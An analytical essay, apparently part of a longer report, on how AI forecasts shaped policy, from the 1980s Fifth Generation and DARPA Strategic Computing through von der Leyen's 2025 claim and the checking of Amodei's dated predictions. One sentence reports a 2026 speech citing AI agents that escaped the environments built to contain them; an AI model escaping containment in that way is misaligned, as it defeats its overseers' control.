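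Feigenbaum had some evidence for the first claim. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24* describes a television appearance in late 1983 in which he said that AI was moving from the laboratory into industry and cited a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh that covered about 500 diseases. McCarthy, who was far more sceptical about the book, agreed that expert systems were starting to produce results that companies would pay for. It was doubtful, though, that these narrow systems showed what the future of all computing would be.

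Feigenbaum also had a stake in two expert-system companies, which *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes in detail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned this history and later stopped funding it. IntelliGenetics, founded in 1980 to sell software to molecular biologists, gave Feigenbaum a significant block of stock and a board seat. Sales were slow by 1983, and at his suggestion the company turned to making a general tool for building expert systems. He had also set up Teknowledge with nineteen other computer scientists, each of whom invested a few thousand dollars and expected a share of the profits.

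Feigenbaum told the House science committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He recommended DARPA, which had long funded his own research, as one of the institutions that could answer the Japanese challenge. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but according to Roland and Shiman, Congress embraced his warning.

DARPA did get the money, and both companies received some of it. Feigenbaum recommended that IntelliGenetics, soon renamed IntelliCorp, apply for a contract just as it was running out of cash. It won one worth about $1.3 million in 1984 and another $2.8 million over the following years. Teknowledge's first contract was for about $1.8 million, and in 1986 a DARPA manager asked for $5.4 million more to continue it. These sums are about 1% of what DARPA's programme eventually cost. They matter for judging Feigenbaum's credibility, but they don't show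 that he was insincere. He had worked on expert systems for well over a decade before he owned shares in either company, and someone who had built his career on the idea would probably think highly of its prospects anyway.

The evidence against DARPA's leaders is much stronger. Its director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, went to Japan to look at the project and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and taking the wrong approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. The argument worked so well that a senior House staff member, Anthony Battista, accused DARPA of being indifferent to Japan and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper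 was requesting.

By his own account, Cooper warned about Japan without believing in the danger, so Congress should have given his warning almost no weight, although few people knew more about the state of American computing. We can infer little about AI predictions in general from this one episode. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected and studied dozens of such predictions.

It is also unclear how much of the money the forecast moved. Kahn had conceived his programme in 1981, and the Reagan administration was already expanding the defence budget. Roland and Shiman consider it futile to guess what would have happened without the Japanese project. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum himself recalled that DARPA used the Fifth Generation as an "excuse" to continue AI funding that dated back to the 1960s. He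 denied that the money for expert systems ran out when the Japanese threat faded. If he is right, part of the American spending would have happened anyway, under another justification.

### What Strategic Computing bought

The American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's plan for it, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated a cost of about $600 million over the first five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal 1984. It promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic "associate" for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. These were meant to drive research on vision, speech, expert systems and faster hardware. The plan's executive summary justified the programme by military needs and recent technical progress, and did not mention Japan. Cooper saved the argument about Japan for Congress.

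Congress approved the programme in December 1983, and by 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on it. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the promised machine intelligence. Neither IntelliCorp nor Teknowledge produced the general-purpose expert system DARPA had wanted. DARPA's managers disagreed about whether to follow promising research wherever it led or to build the three applications. The components that worked often failed to connect with each other.

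Some of the money was well spent. DARPA used Strategic Computing to support MOSIS, an existing service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured. The programme also helped turn massively parallel computers from laboratory ideas into usable machines, although they were hard to program and Thinking Machines, one of the main manufacturers, later stopped making hardware. By the end of the decade, America's lead over Japan in AI and software had grown. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit but note that Japan might have fallen behind anyway.

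Many veterans of the programme think it made a historic contribution to computing. The review essay *ARPA and SCI* calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. These judgements differ partly because expectations differed. Someone who thought Congress was paying for intelligent machines will see a failure. Kahn mostly wanted to rebuild American computer research after the cuts of the 1970s, and by that standard the programme did fairly well.

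### Lighthill's cuts and the Alvey programme

Ten years earlier, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded academic science, had asked Sir James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge, best known for his work on fluids, and had no career or business interest in the outcome.

Lighthill's report, published in 1973, divided the field into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as machines that recognise printed characters. The second used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both were worthwhile, despite some disappointing results, but that the first belonged with engineering and the second with biology or psychology. The third part, which made AI a subject of its own, was the attempt to bridge the other two by building general-purpose robots and reasoning programs, and he thought this had failed.

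His main reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program considers ten possible actions at every step, there are ten billion possible sequences after ten steps. Researchers had built programs that worked in small artificial worlds, but Lighthill saw little reason to think they would work in larger ones. He thought the successful programs worked largely because people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

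AI researchers replied to Lighthill in print and in a televised debate. John McCarthy, who later reviewed Feigenbaum's book, objected that Lighthill's scheme left out their main scientific activity, studying how problems can be solved regardless of the application or of how brains solve them. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways around it. But he also complained that they too often got a computer to do something new and called it a result without identifying what had made it work.

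Lighthill was right about the near future, since general-purpose robots did not arrive in the 1970s or 1980s. He also found a weakness that expert systems would share, since they depended on knowledge that people had to collect and keep up to date. In the Computer History Museum transcript, Feigenbaum says that one expert system, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its products, cost $2.7 million a year to maintain because the products kept changing. But a field can be decades from its goal and still be worth funding, particularly when the research is cheap. After the report, support for AI in Britain shrank, and the work continued at only a few universities.

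Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, civil servants and businesspeople to explore the idea. Negotiations between the British computer company ICL and Japan's Fujitsu suggested that the two countries could cooperate only in very specific areas. Britain set up its own Alvey programme instead, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and supported research across information technology, including the knowledge engineering that Feigenbaum was promoting. Within about a decade, the British government had cut back AI research on an outsider's advice and then paid to expand it, largely in response to a foreign forecast. Alvey's defenders point to the collaboration it encouraged between universities and firms, but it did not keep the British computer industry independent. Fujitsu bought control of ICL in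 the year the programme ended.

### What governments could have known

Other problems were already visible in 1983, though nobody could be sure how quickly ordinary processors would improve. In his review, McCarthy separated the parts of the Japanese plan that engineers could schedule from those they couldn't. He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, but giving computers common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could plan for a particular year. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". The online post *fifth generation* (Haddad, 1984), which reproduced the review, shows that the public could also read it in the April 1984 issue of *Reason* magazine.

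McCarthy was an interested party too. Common sense was his research subject, and he wanted funders to support proposals from individual researchers instead of a single national plan. But a government official didn't have to trust him, because anyone could have asked ICOT the same question, or asked Feigenbaum which of his predictions depended on discoveries nobody had made yet.

The Pentagon heard similar doubts from its own advisers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, took part in a Defense Science Board study of Strategic Computing, and both doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Their objections appeared deep inside a report on a programme that was already under way.

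Congress heard mostly from people who gained from the alarm. Cooper and Kahn had the best evidence against the Japanese threat, but they needed the threat to sell their programme. A committee might have learned more by asking them separately what they had seen in Japan, and whether ICOT's approach was likely to work, than it did by asking whether America should respond.

It is hard to say how much money the mistake wasted, because much of the spending produced something useful. Brooks worried more about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready to be solved, and McCarthy thought that the hope of quick applications was already drawing too many students away from basic research. The inflated expectations also hurt AI. When the start-ups failed to deliver products as fast as their investors expected, confidence in the field collapsed, and in 1987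 a new head of DARPA's computing office began withdrawing support from expert systems.

The spending that held up best was the spending that depended least on the forecast. University researchers would have needed a way to get their chips made whether intelligent machines were ten years away or fifty, which makes MOSIS an early example of a robust policy. Brooks's appendix to the Defense Science Board report had similarly recommended that the Pentagon promote "super microcomputers", small machines that commercial competition was already improving. Strategic Computing instead bought its researchers specialised AI workstations, at about the time the rest of the field was switching to cheaper general-purpose ones.

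## The European Commission's 2025 claim and the argument that hype distorts policy

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and budgets for the member states and the European Parliament to decide on. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025, she argued that the EU budget after 2027 should leave more money uncommitted, and she used AI as an example. During the last budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

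In the 1980s American officials passed on a Japanese forecast to the people who controlled public money. Von der Leyen did something similar with a forecast that came largely from American companies. She gave no source for either date and didn't explain what "approach human reasoning" meant.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had earlier been more cautious. In her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason." She said that some people thought it would take five years and others disagreed. She called for a community of independent scientists with the resources to evaluate the risks of AI and the freedom to speak about them.

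By February 2025 von der Leyen was giving a date, but she attributed it to others. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she told a summit in Paris (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). Three months later she said "we expect" instead of "some expect".

The predicted date hardly changed between Paris and the budget speech, but the later wording put the Commission's authority behind it. A listener could reasonably assume that the Commission had studied the question and reached its own view. If it had only repeated what company leaders said, the speech contained no new evidence for anyone who had already heard them.

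### What the Commission had relied on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what the statement was based on, and received an answer after about three months. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission referred to professional knowledge and an analysis of scientific literature, and cited four people. Three were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which both build advanced AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

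The ICCL's campaign focused on the executives, and *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) likewise names only those three. If L'Indipendente's account of the reply is right, leaving out Bengio made the Commission's evidence look weaker than it was. Bengio has no AI models or chips to sell. He does have a different kind of interest, because he campaigns for caution about advanced AI, but a forecast of "soon" from him should still carry more weight than the same forecast from Altman. Forecasts from Huang and Amodei add little to Altman's.

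The list also doesn't prove that these four people's statements led to the sentence in the speech, because the Commission supplied it only after someone had asked for a justification. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission hadn't disclosed its use of AI. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that its staff use AI in their daily work under human oversight. An official may have found the linked source while preparing the speech, or months later while looking for something to support it. If it was found later, the Commission had even less basis for its forecast than the critics supposed.

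### The open letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine companies' marketing claims carefully, and seek impartial scientific evidence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories, and within a week there were more than 200. They came from cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*.

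Part of the letter appears in peberanek's blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The signatories called the executives' forecasts marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology", and said that repeating them damaged the EU's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. They also worried that Commission staff would find it harder to assess claims by the companies they were supposed to regulate.

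This is convincing as a complaint about procedure. The Commission regulates the companies that Amodei and Altman run. Its president presented an expectation favorable to those companies as the Commission's own, and when the ICCL asked for the basis, the Commission offered no forecast or test of its own. That would be poor practice even if the expectation proved correct.

The signatories had a weaker case against the forecast itself. They called it inaccurate in November 2025, before the year it referred to had begun. They could fairly say that the Commission hadn't supported it, but to show that it was false they needed evidence about AI, not just about the executives' motives. They also contrasted the forecasts with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, so a forecast of 2050 would fail that standard too.

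Some accounts of the letter also cite a scientific consensus. *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, saubeidl's short summary of a report by the news site Euractiv, attributes to the signatories the claim that scientists agree AI is unlikely to reach human parity before 2050. The passage that peberanek quotes does not contain this claim, so the wording may not be the signatories' own. The claim would be hard to defend, because surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about dates.

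The number of signatures can't establish a consensus either. People sign a letter because they agree with it, and nobody knows how many read this one and declined. Combs mentions that by October 2025 hundreds of prominent people had signed a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. Anyone who counts signatures as evidence that AGI is far off must also count these as evidence that some experts take it seriously.

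The Commission did not retract the statement in its reply. A spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, but was saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", as RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

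This reply is partly fair. Von der Leyen had said "approach", and several reports and criticisms, including MLex's summary and a column at TechCentral.ie, changed it to "reach". But "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction, and preparing for several scenarios is different from telling an audience which one to expect. If the Commission meant what the spokesperson said, the Paris wording, "some expect", would have expressed it better.

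### What the sentence changed

The forecast appeared in a passage about budget flexibility. Von der Leyen said that the EU had allocated 90% of its current budget at the start, in 2019 and 2020, and that the tools for adjusting it later were worth less than 4%. The pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine had then forced officials to improvise. She argued that the EU should commit less of its money in advance because nobody could know what was coming next, citing AI and natural disasters as examples of this uncertainty.

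That argument hardly depends on AI approaching human reasoning in 2026. If the expected date had moved by 24 years since the last negotiations, such dates are a poor basis for a seven-year budget. Von der Leyen drew this conclusion herself when she called it "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. If her new date had also turned out badly wrong, that would have been another reason to keep some money uncommitted.

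In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen presented in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The proposal would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leave part of the money unallocated (Euronews, 2025). By then her main justification was that the EU found it hard to fund quick responses to successive crises. The EU was still negotiating the budget in the autumn of 2026, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. So the forecast was at most one of several arguments for a proposal that had not yet become law.

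The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is a better candidate for a policy that AGI forecasts influenced. It dates from 9 April, six weeks before the budget speech, so the speech can't have caused it, but the same expectations may have shaped both. In the plan, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", a phrase that Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*.

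The plan's most expensive element is a set of AI "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies and researchers could train very large models. The trade publication Capacity, which saw the plan before its release, reported in *Inside Brussels' blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* that the gigafactories would support models approaching AGI. The initial figure for them was €20 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. By the autumn of 2026, the Commission was planning seven gigafactories and mobilising about €30 billion for them, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

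Someone who expects AGI soon will place more value on a site for training very large models, but the Commission had other reasons to want one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who presented the plan, spoke of competitiveness, security and independence. In autumn 2026, von der Leyen warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, outsiders would decide what Europeans could access (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). That concern applies to ordinary business software as much as to AGI. As with Strategic Computing in the 1980s, the forecast made the spending easier to justify, but it is unclear how much less would have been spent without it.

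Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL and signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane, who researches AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, allege wider effects. They point to the Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. They also cite an internal chatbot project, GPT@EC, estimated to cost €7 million over three years, and the cloud contracts it relies on, for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. They criticise the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, noting that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

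These costs are real, but Shrishak and Birhane don't show that belief in AGI caused them. The cloud payments began years before von der Leyen's forecast. Whether an office chatbot is worth €7 million doesn't depend on whether AI ever reasons like a person. The data centre target is harder to judge because it reflects expected demand for AI, which exaggerated claims may have inflated. But much of the relevant hype is about what current products can do for a business, rather than when AGI might arrive.

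### How hype could distort beliefs

The critics' general argument starts with vague terms. "Human reasoning" could mean solving logic puzzles, doing a lawyer's job or thinking the way people do. A speaker can suggest the most impressive meaning to investors and fall back on a modest one when challenged, as the Commission's spokesperson did with "approach". Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves's 2025 paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes AGI as a long-running promise that attracts money and political attention although nobody has clearly defined it or shown it is feasible.

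Journalists and officials then repeat the claim without its qualifications. Von der Leyen's three speeches show this unusually clearly, because anyone can compare their wording. Shrishak and Birhane also cite Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who declared that machines now surpass people in intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have heard it before, so repetition also makes a claim more convincing than it should be.

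Investors and governments commit money because of these expectations, and other people then treat the money as evidence. In Paris, von der Leyen welcomed a pledge of €150 billion for AI from companies and investors and announced another €50 billion to "top up" the sum. Investors may conclude from such government commitments that officials know something, while officials draw the same conclusion about investors, so that each side's confidence rests partly on the other's. The investors may still have good reasons of their own, so anyone weighing their confidence has to ask what they knew before the governments joined in.

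Critics also say that hype distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies use the prospect of AGI to override objections, since almost any present harm looks small beside a machine that will supposedly solve everything. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna argue that fears about AI are part of the same marketing. Meanwhile, they say, unreliable and unfair products are spreading through healthcare, education and law enforcement.

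This is plausible for a legislature with limited time or a funder with a fixed budget, but it isn't true of attention in general. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public opinion after people read a few headlines, and a ministry that must choose which of two problems to staff faces a harder trade-off.

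Finally, a forecast can help make itself true. Moore's law is the best-known example, and a benign one. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. The whole industry came to use his prediction as a timetable. Chipmakers expected their rivals to meet it, so they had to keep up, and equipment suppliers knew when their customers would need the next generation of machines. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps showing what each part of the supply chain had to deliver and when.

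Moore's law could work this way because anyone could count the components, and money and coordination were enough to overcome most of the obstacles. AGI forecasts may partly work the same way. If investors believe them, companies can buy more computing power, which has so far produced more capable models. But belief can't supply a missing scientific idea. The Fifth Generation project had a schedule, public money and committed companies, but it didn't give computers common sense.

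A forecast with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it can still make AGI more likely to come soon if it persuades people to fund the research. A listener who learns that such a forecast has raised €100 billion should shorten their own timeline somewhat because of the research the money will fund.

Self-fulfilment also creates a difficulty for some critics, who can't consistently complain both that hype wastes money and that it brings AGI closer. If hype directs enough money into AI to bring AGI closer, the forecasts are less empty than the word "hype" implies. If AGI is impossible with current methods, the money will be wasted, but the forecasts can't be self-fulfilling. A critic may reasonably be unsure which of these is true.

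### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Whether von der Leyen's date was right depends almost entirely on what she meant. Read literally, "approach" only requires AI to get closer to human reasoning, which was already happening in 2025 and hardly worth announcing for the following year. A more useful reading is that AI would come close to skilled people on difficult reasoning problems. By the autumn of 2026 it had done so, at least on tests, with the best systems scoring at or near the maximum on some of the hardest tests of mathematics and abstract puzzles. On this reading, her date was right and 2050 was more than two decades too late.

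If von der Leyen meant that AI could replace a person's judgement across most kinds of work, the evidence doesn't support her. In September 2026 she said the key was "creating the value that AI has not yet delivered", quoted in Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Slow adoption may explain some of that gap, since a firm can take years to reorganise its work around a tool that already works well. But if AI reasoned as reliably as a good employee in every respect, firms would presumably have needed less encouragement from the Commission to adopt it.

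A cognitive scientist might instead mean that AI reaches its answers by a process like a person's. Test scores can't settle whether it does, because very different processes can produce the same correct answer. How AI reaches its answers often matters less to governments than to scientists. In the same speech, von der Leyen cited AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped the environments built to contain them. Someone defending a hospital's network against such an agent will care mainly about what it can do.

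So the date that the signatories called unscientific and inaccurate turned out to be right in one important sense. That doesn't justify the Commission's method, since relying on interested parties can produce a correct answer by luck, and a phrase this vague was likely to come true in some sense. But it does show the risk of concluding that a claim is false because of who made it. Sceptics' assessments can also become outdated. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on AI hype among researchers, describes the language models of its time as largely untrustworthy and "perhaps of limited practical utility". Concerns about reliability remain, but 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, by the Commission's figures, and many of them must at least have expected it to be useful.

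Von der Leyen has continued to rely on company leaders. In her September 2026 speech she said the heads of the most advanced AI companies, whom she didn't name, had told the EU it was time to slow down work on self-improving models. She promised to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support a slowdown. She also announced joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying advanced models. If that work goes ahead, the Commission will have some evidence of its own about what AI can do. It produced no such evidence when the ICCL asked about the 2025 forecast.

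## Dated predictions by AI company leaders, checked against what happened

The European Commission took its 2025 forecast largely from company leaders, who had been naming dates for years. Some of those dates have now passed, so readers can compare the predictions with what happened to help judge how often executives would say "soon" regardless of the truth. The record is short and hard to interpret, mainly because few of the leaders defined success.

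### How to grade a prediction

Grading a prediction requires the speaker's exact words, the date, a definition of the key term, a deadline, the speaker's stake at the time, the outcome, and the name of whoever measured it.

Whether an AGI forecast came true can depend entirely on how AGI is defined. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in early 2026 that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, he counted an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars as AGI, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a much harder test. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes him asking whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. If both men had forecast AGI for 2026, the same AI systems would have proved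 Huang right and Hassabis wrong by their own definitions.

It also matters who decides whether a prediction came true. Companies often judge their own, as OpenAI did when it announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern.

A speaker's stake changes over time, so it should be dated along with the prediction. In March 2025, when Dario Amodei made the predictions discussed below, Anthropic had just raised $3.5 billion from private investors. By November 2026 it was offering shares to the public, and he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* puts the offering at 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in all. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* mentions that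 the company had gone public by early December. Nobody can check the forecast about diseases until the mid-2030s, long after the buyers have paid for their shares. The main protection that American law gives companies for forward-looking statements doesn't cover an initial public offering, so the video carried some legal risk. But investors would have little basis to sue over the forecast, because it contains "I think" and comes due in ten years.

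### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's best-known prediction had a much shorter deadline. At a public Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that after twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and judge whether a design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that they would lose their jobs that year.

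He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant all the code in the world, he was far off. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the surveys would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be 90%.

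A kinder reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that reading a little over seven months after the prediction. Its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* drew on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would also be closer to 90% counting every script that is run once and thrown away, but few listeners would have understood the prediction that way.

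Amodei still claimed success, telling Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Journalists reported his first answer. Redwood's author was more troubled by the claim of success than by the missed deadline, and concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve less trust than precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents, which have more safeguards against false statements.

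Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A footnote explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. The stricter figure is probably a little low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code wasn't written by hand either. Google has reported 75% for its own new code. The difference between the two companies' figures means little, because each did its own counting and they may not count the same things.

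Before Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Amodei was therefore predicting a rise from a few per cent to 90% within six months. That share took about seven months to reach half and perhaps fourteen to pass 80%. He overestimated the speed by a factor of two or more, but a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate.

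Redwood's author also quantified the error. He read "three to six months" as an even chance by about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance by six months and a 35% chance of a miss. Two forecasters can be compared by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. A critic who put 75% on a miss would beat Amodei by a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.35, or about 2.1 to 1, which is 1.1 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The author had predicted a miss without publishing a full set of probabilities, but he guesses that he would have scored a little over one bit better than Amodei. A ratio of about two in favour of the critic's way of thinking is worth noticing but is no reason to ignore Amodei next time. The author's own new estimate was that Anthropic would reach 90% nine to fifteen months after Amodei spoke. The strict measure was somewhere above 80% at fourteen months,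 so his estimate was close but may also have been slightly early.

The twelve-month prediction came due in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, hadn't written any code for more than two months. For some engineers, then, the prediction came true early. Across the whole company, AI wrote just over 80% of the code in May, which isn't "essentially all", but Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so the prediction can't be counted as wrong.

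Even a correct prediction would have been less informative than it seemed. Redwood's author guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Anthropic's newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic published these numbers in June 2026 and had a reason to want impressive ones, because it was then preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026).

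### Powerful AI by early 2027

Four days before Amodei spoke about code, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The document said that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025), but Anthropic's website said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The website attributed this forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had said only that such systems could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The website left out these qualifications, much as von der Leyen's "some expect" became "we expect".

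The company also told the White House, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On 10 March, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two or three years, "maybe four", and that he was 70% or 80% confident. Within a week, Anthropic and its chief executive had given dates from late 2026 to early 2029, so anyone grading "Anthropic's forecast" has to choose one.

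This definition of powerful AI is better than most. Such an AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface a human worker can, and work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. It would also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

Anthropic used the forecast to support six groups of requests:

- **Testing:** keep the federal AI Safety Institute, and give the government the means to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks.
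- **Export controls:** restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China, and make countries at high risk of chip smuggling sign agreements before they host large data centres.
- **Security:** open classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, to make it harder for anyone to steal a model.
- **Energy:** build 50 gigawatts of extra power for the AI industry by 2027.
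- **Government use:** find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.
- **Economic data:** use census surveys to track how people and businesses use AI.

Anthropic would profit from cheap power and from a government that buys AI for every office, and export controls hurt its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic would also have to undergo testing, and it gains little from a better census. Semafor summarized the energy request with Trump's slogan "build, baby, build". *What AI companies want from Trump*, a review of the companies' submissions in the newsletter Transformer, called Anthropic's safety proposals "nothing particularly stringent". Such mild proposals seem inconsistent with a forecast of Nobel-level machines within two years. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, later said that safety advocates had limited themselves to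 steps like transparency laws, export controls and data collection because nothing more had seemed possible.

Only the energy target depended heavily on the date, since 50 gigawatts by 2027 isn't useful unless companies are ready to use it by then. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Anthropic had a reason to claim influence, and other AI companies also wanted power plants, so it's hard to tell whether the forecast changed the plan.

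In early December 2026, the website's version of the forecast had a few months left and looked likely to be wrong. The best evidence is Anthropic's own, from that spring. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running experiments that someone else had specified, but it was much worse at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is a serious shortfall because scientists win Nobel Prizes largely for choosing good problems. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

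Amodei's date has also moved. In November 2025, Redwood Research called Anthropic the only AI company known to have an official AGI date, and noted that its co-founder Jack Clark had stood by that date in September. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years away, a line quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June he said that powerful AI was likely if the current trend continued for "a year or two longer". That puts the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which is later than the website's wording implied (about the start of 2027) but no later than what he told the Council on Foreign Relations.

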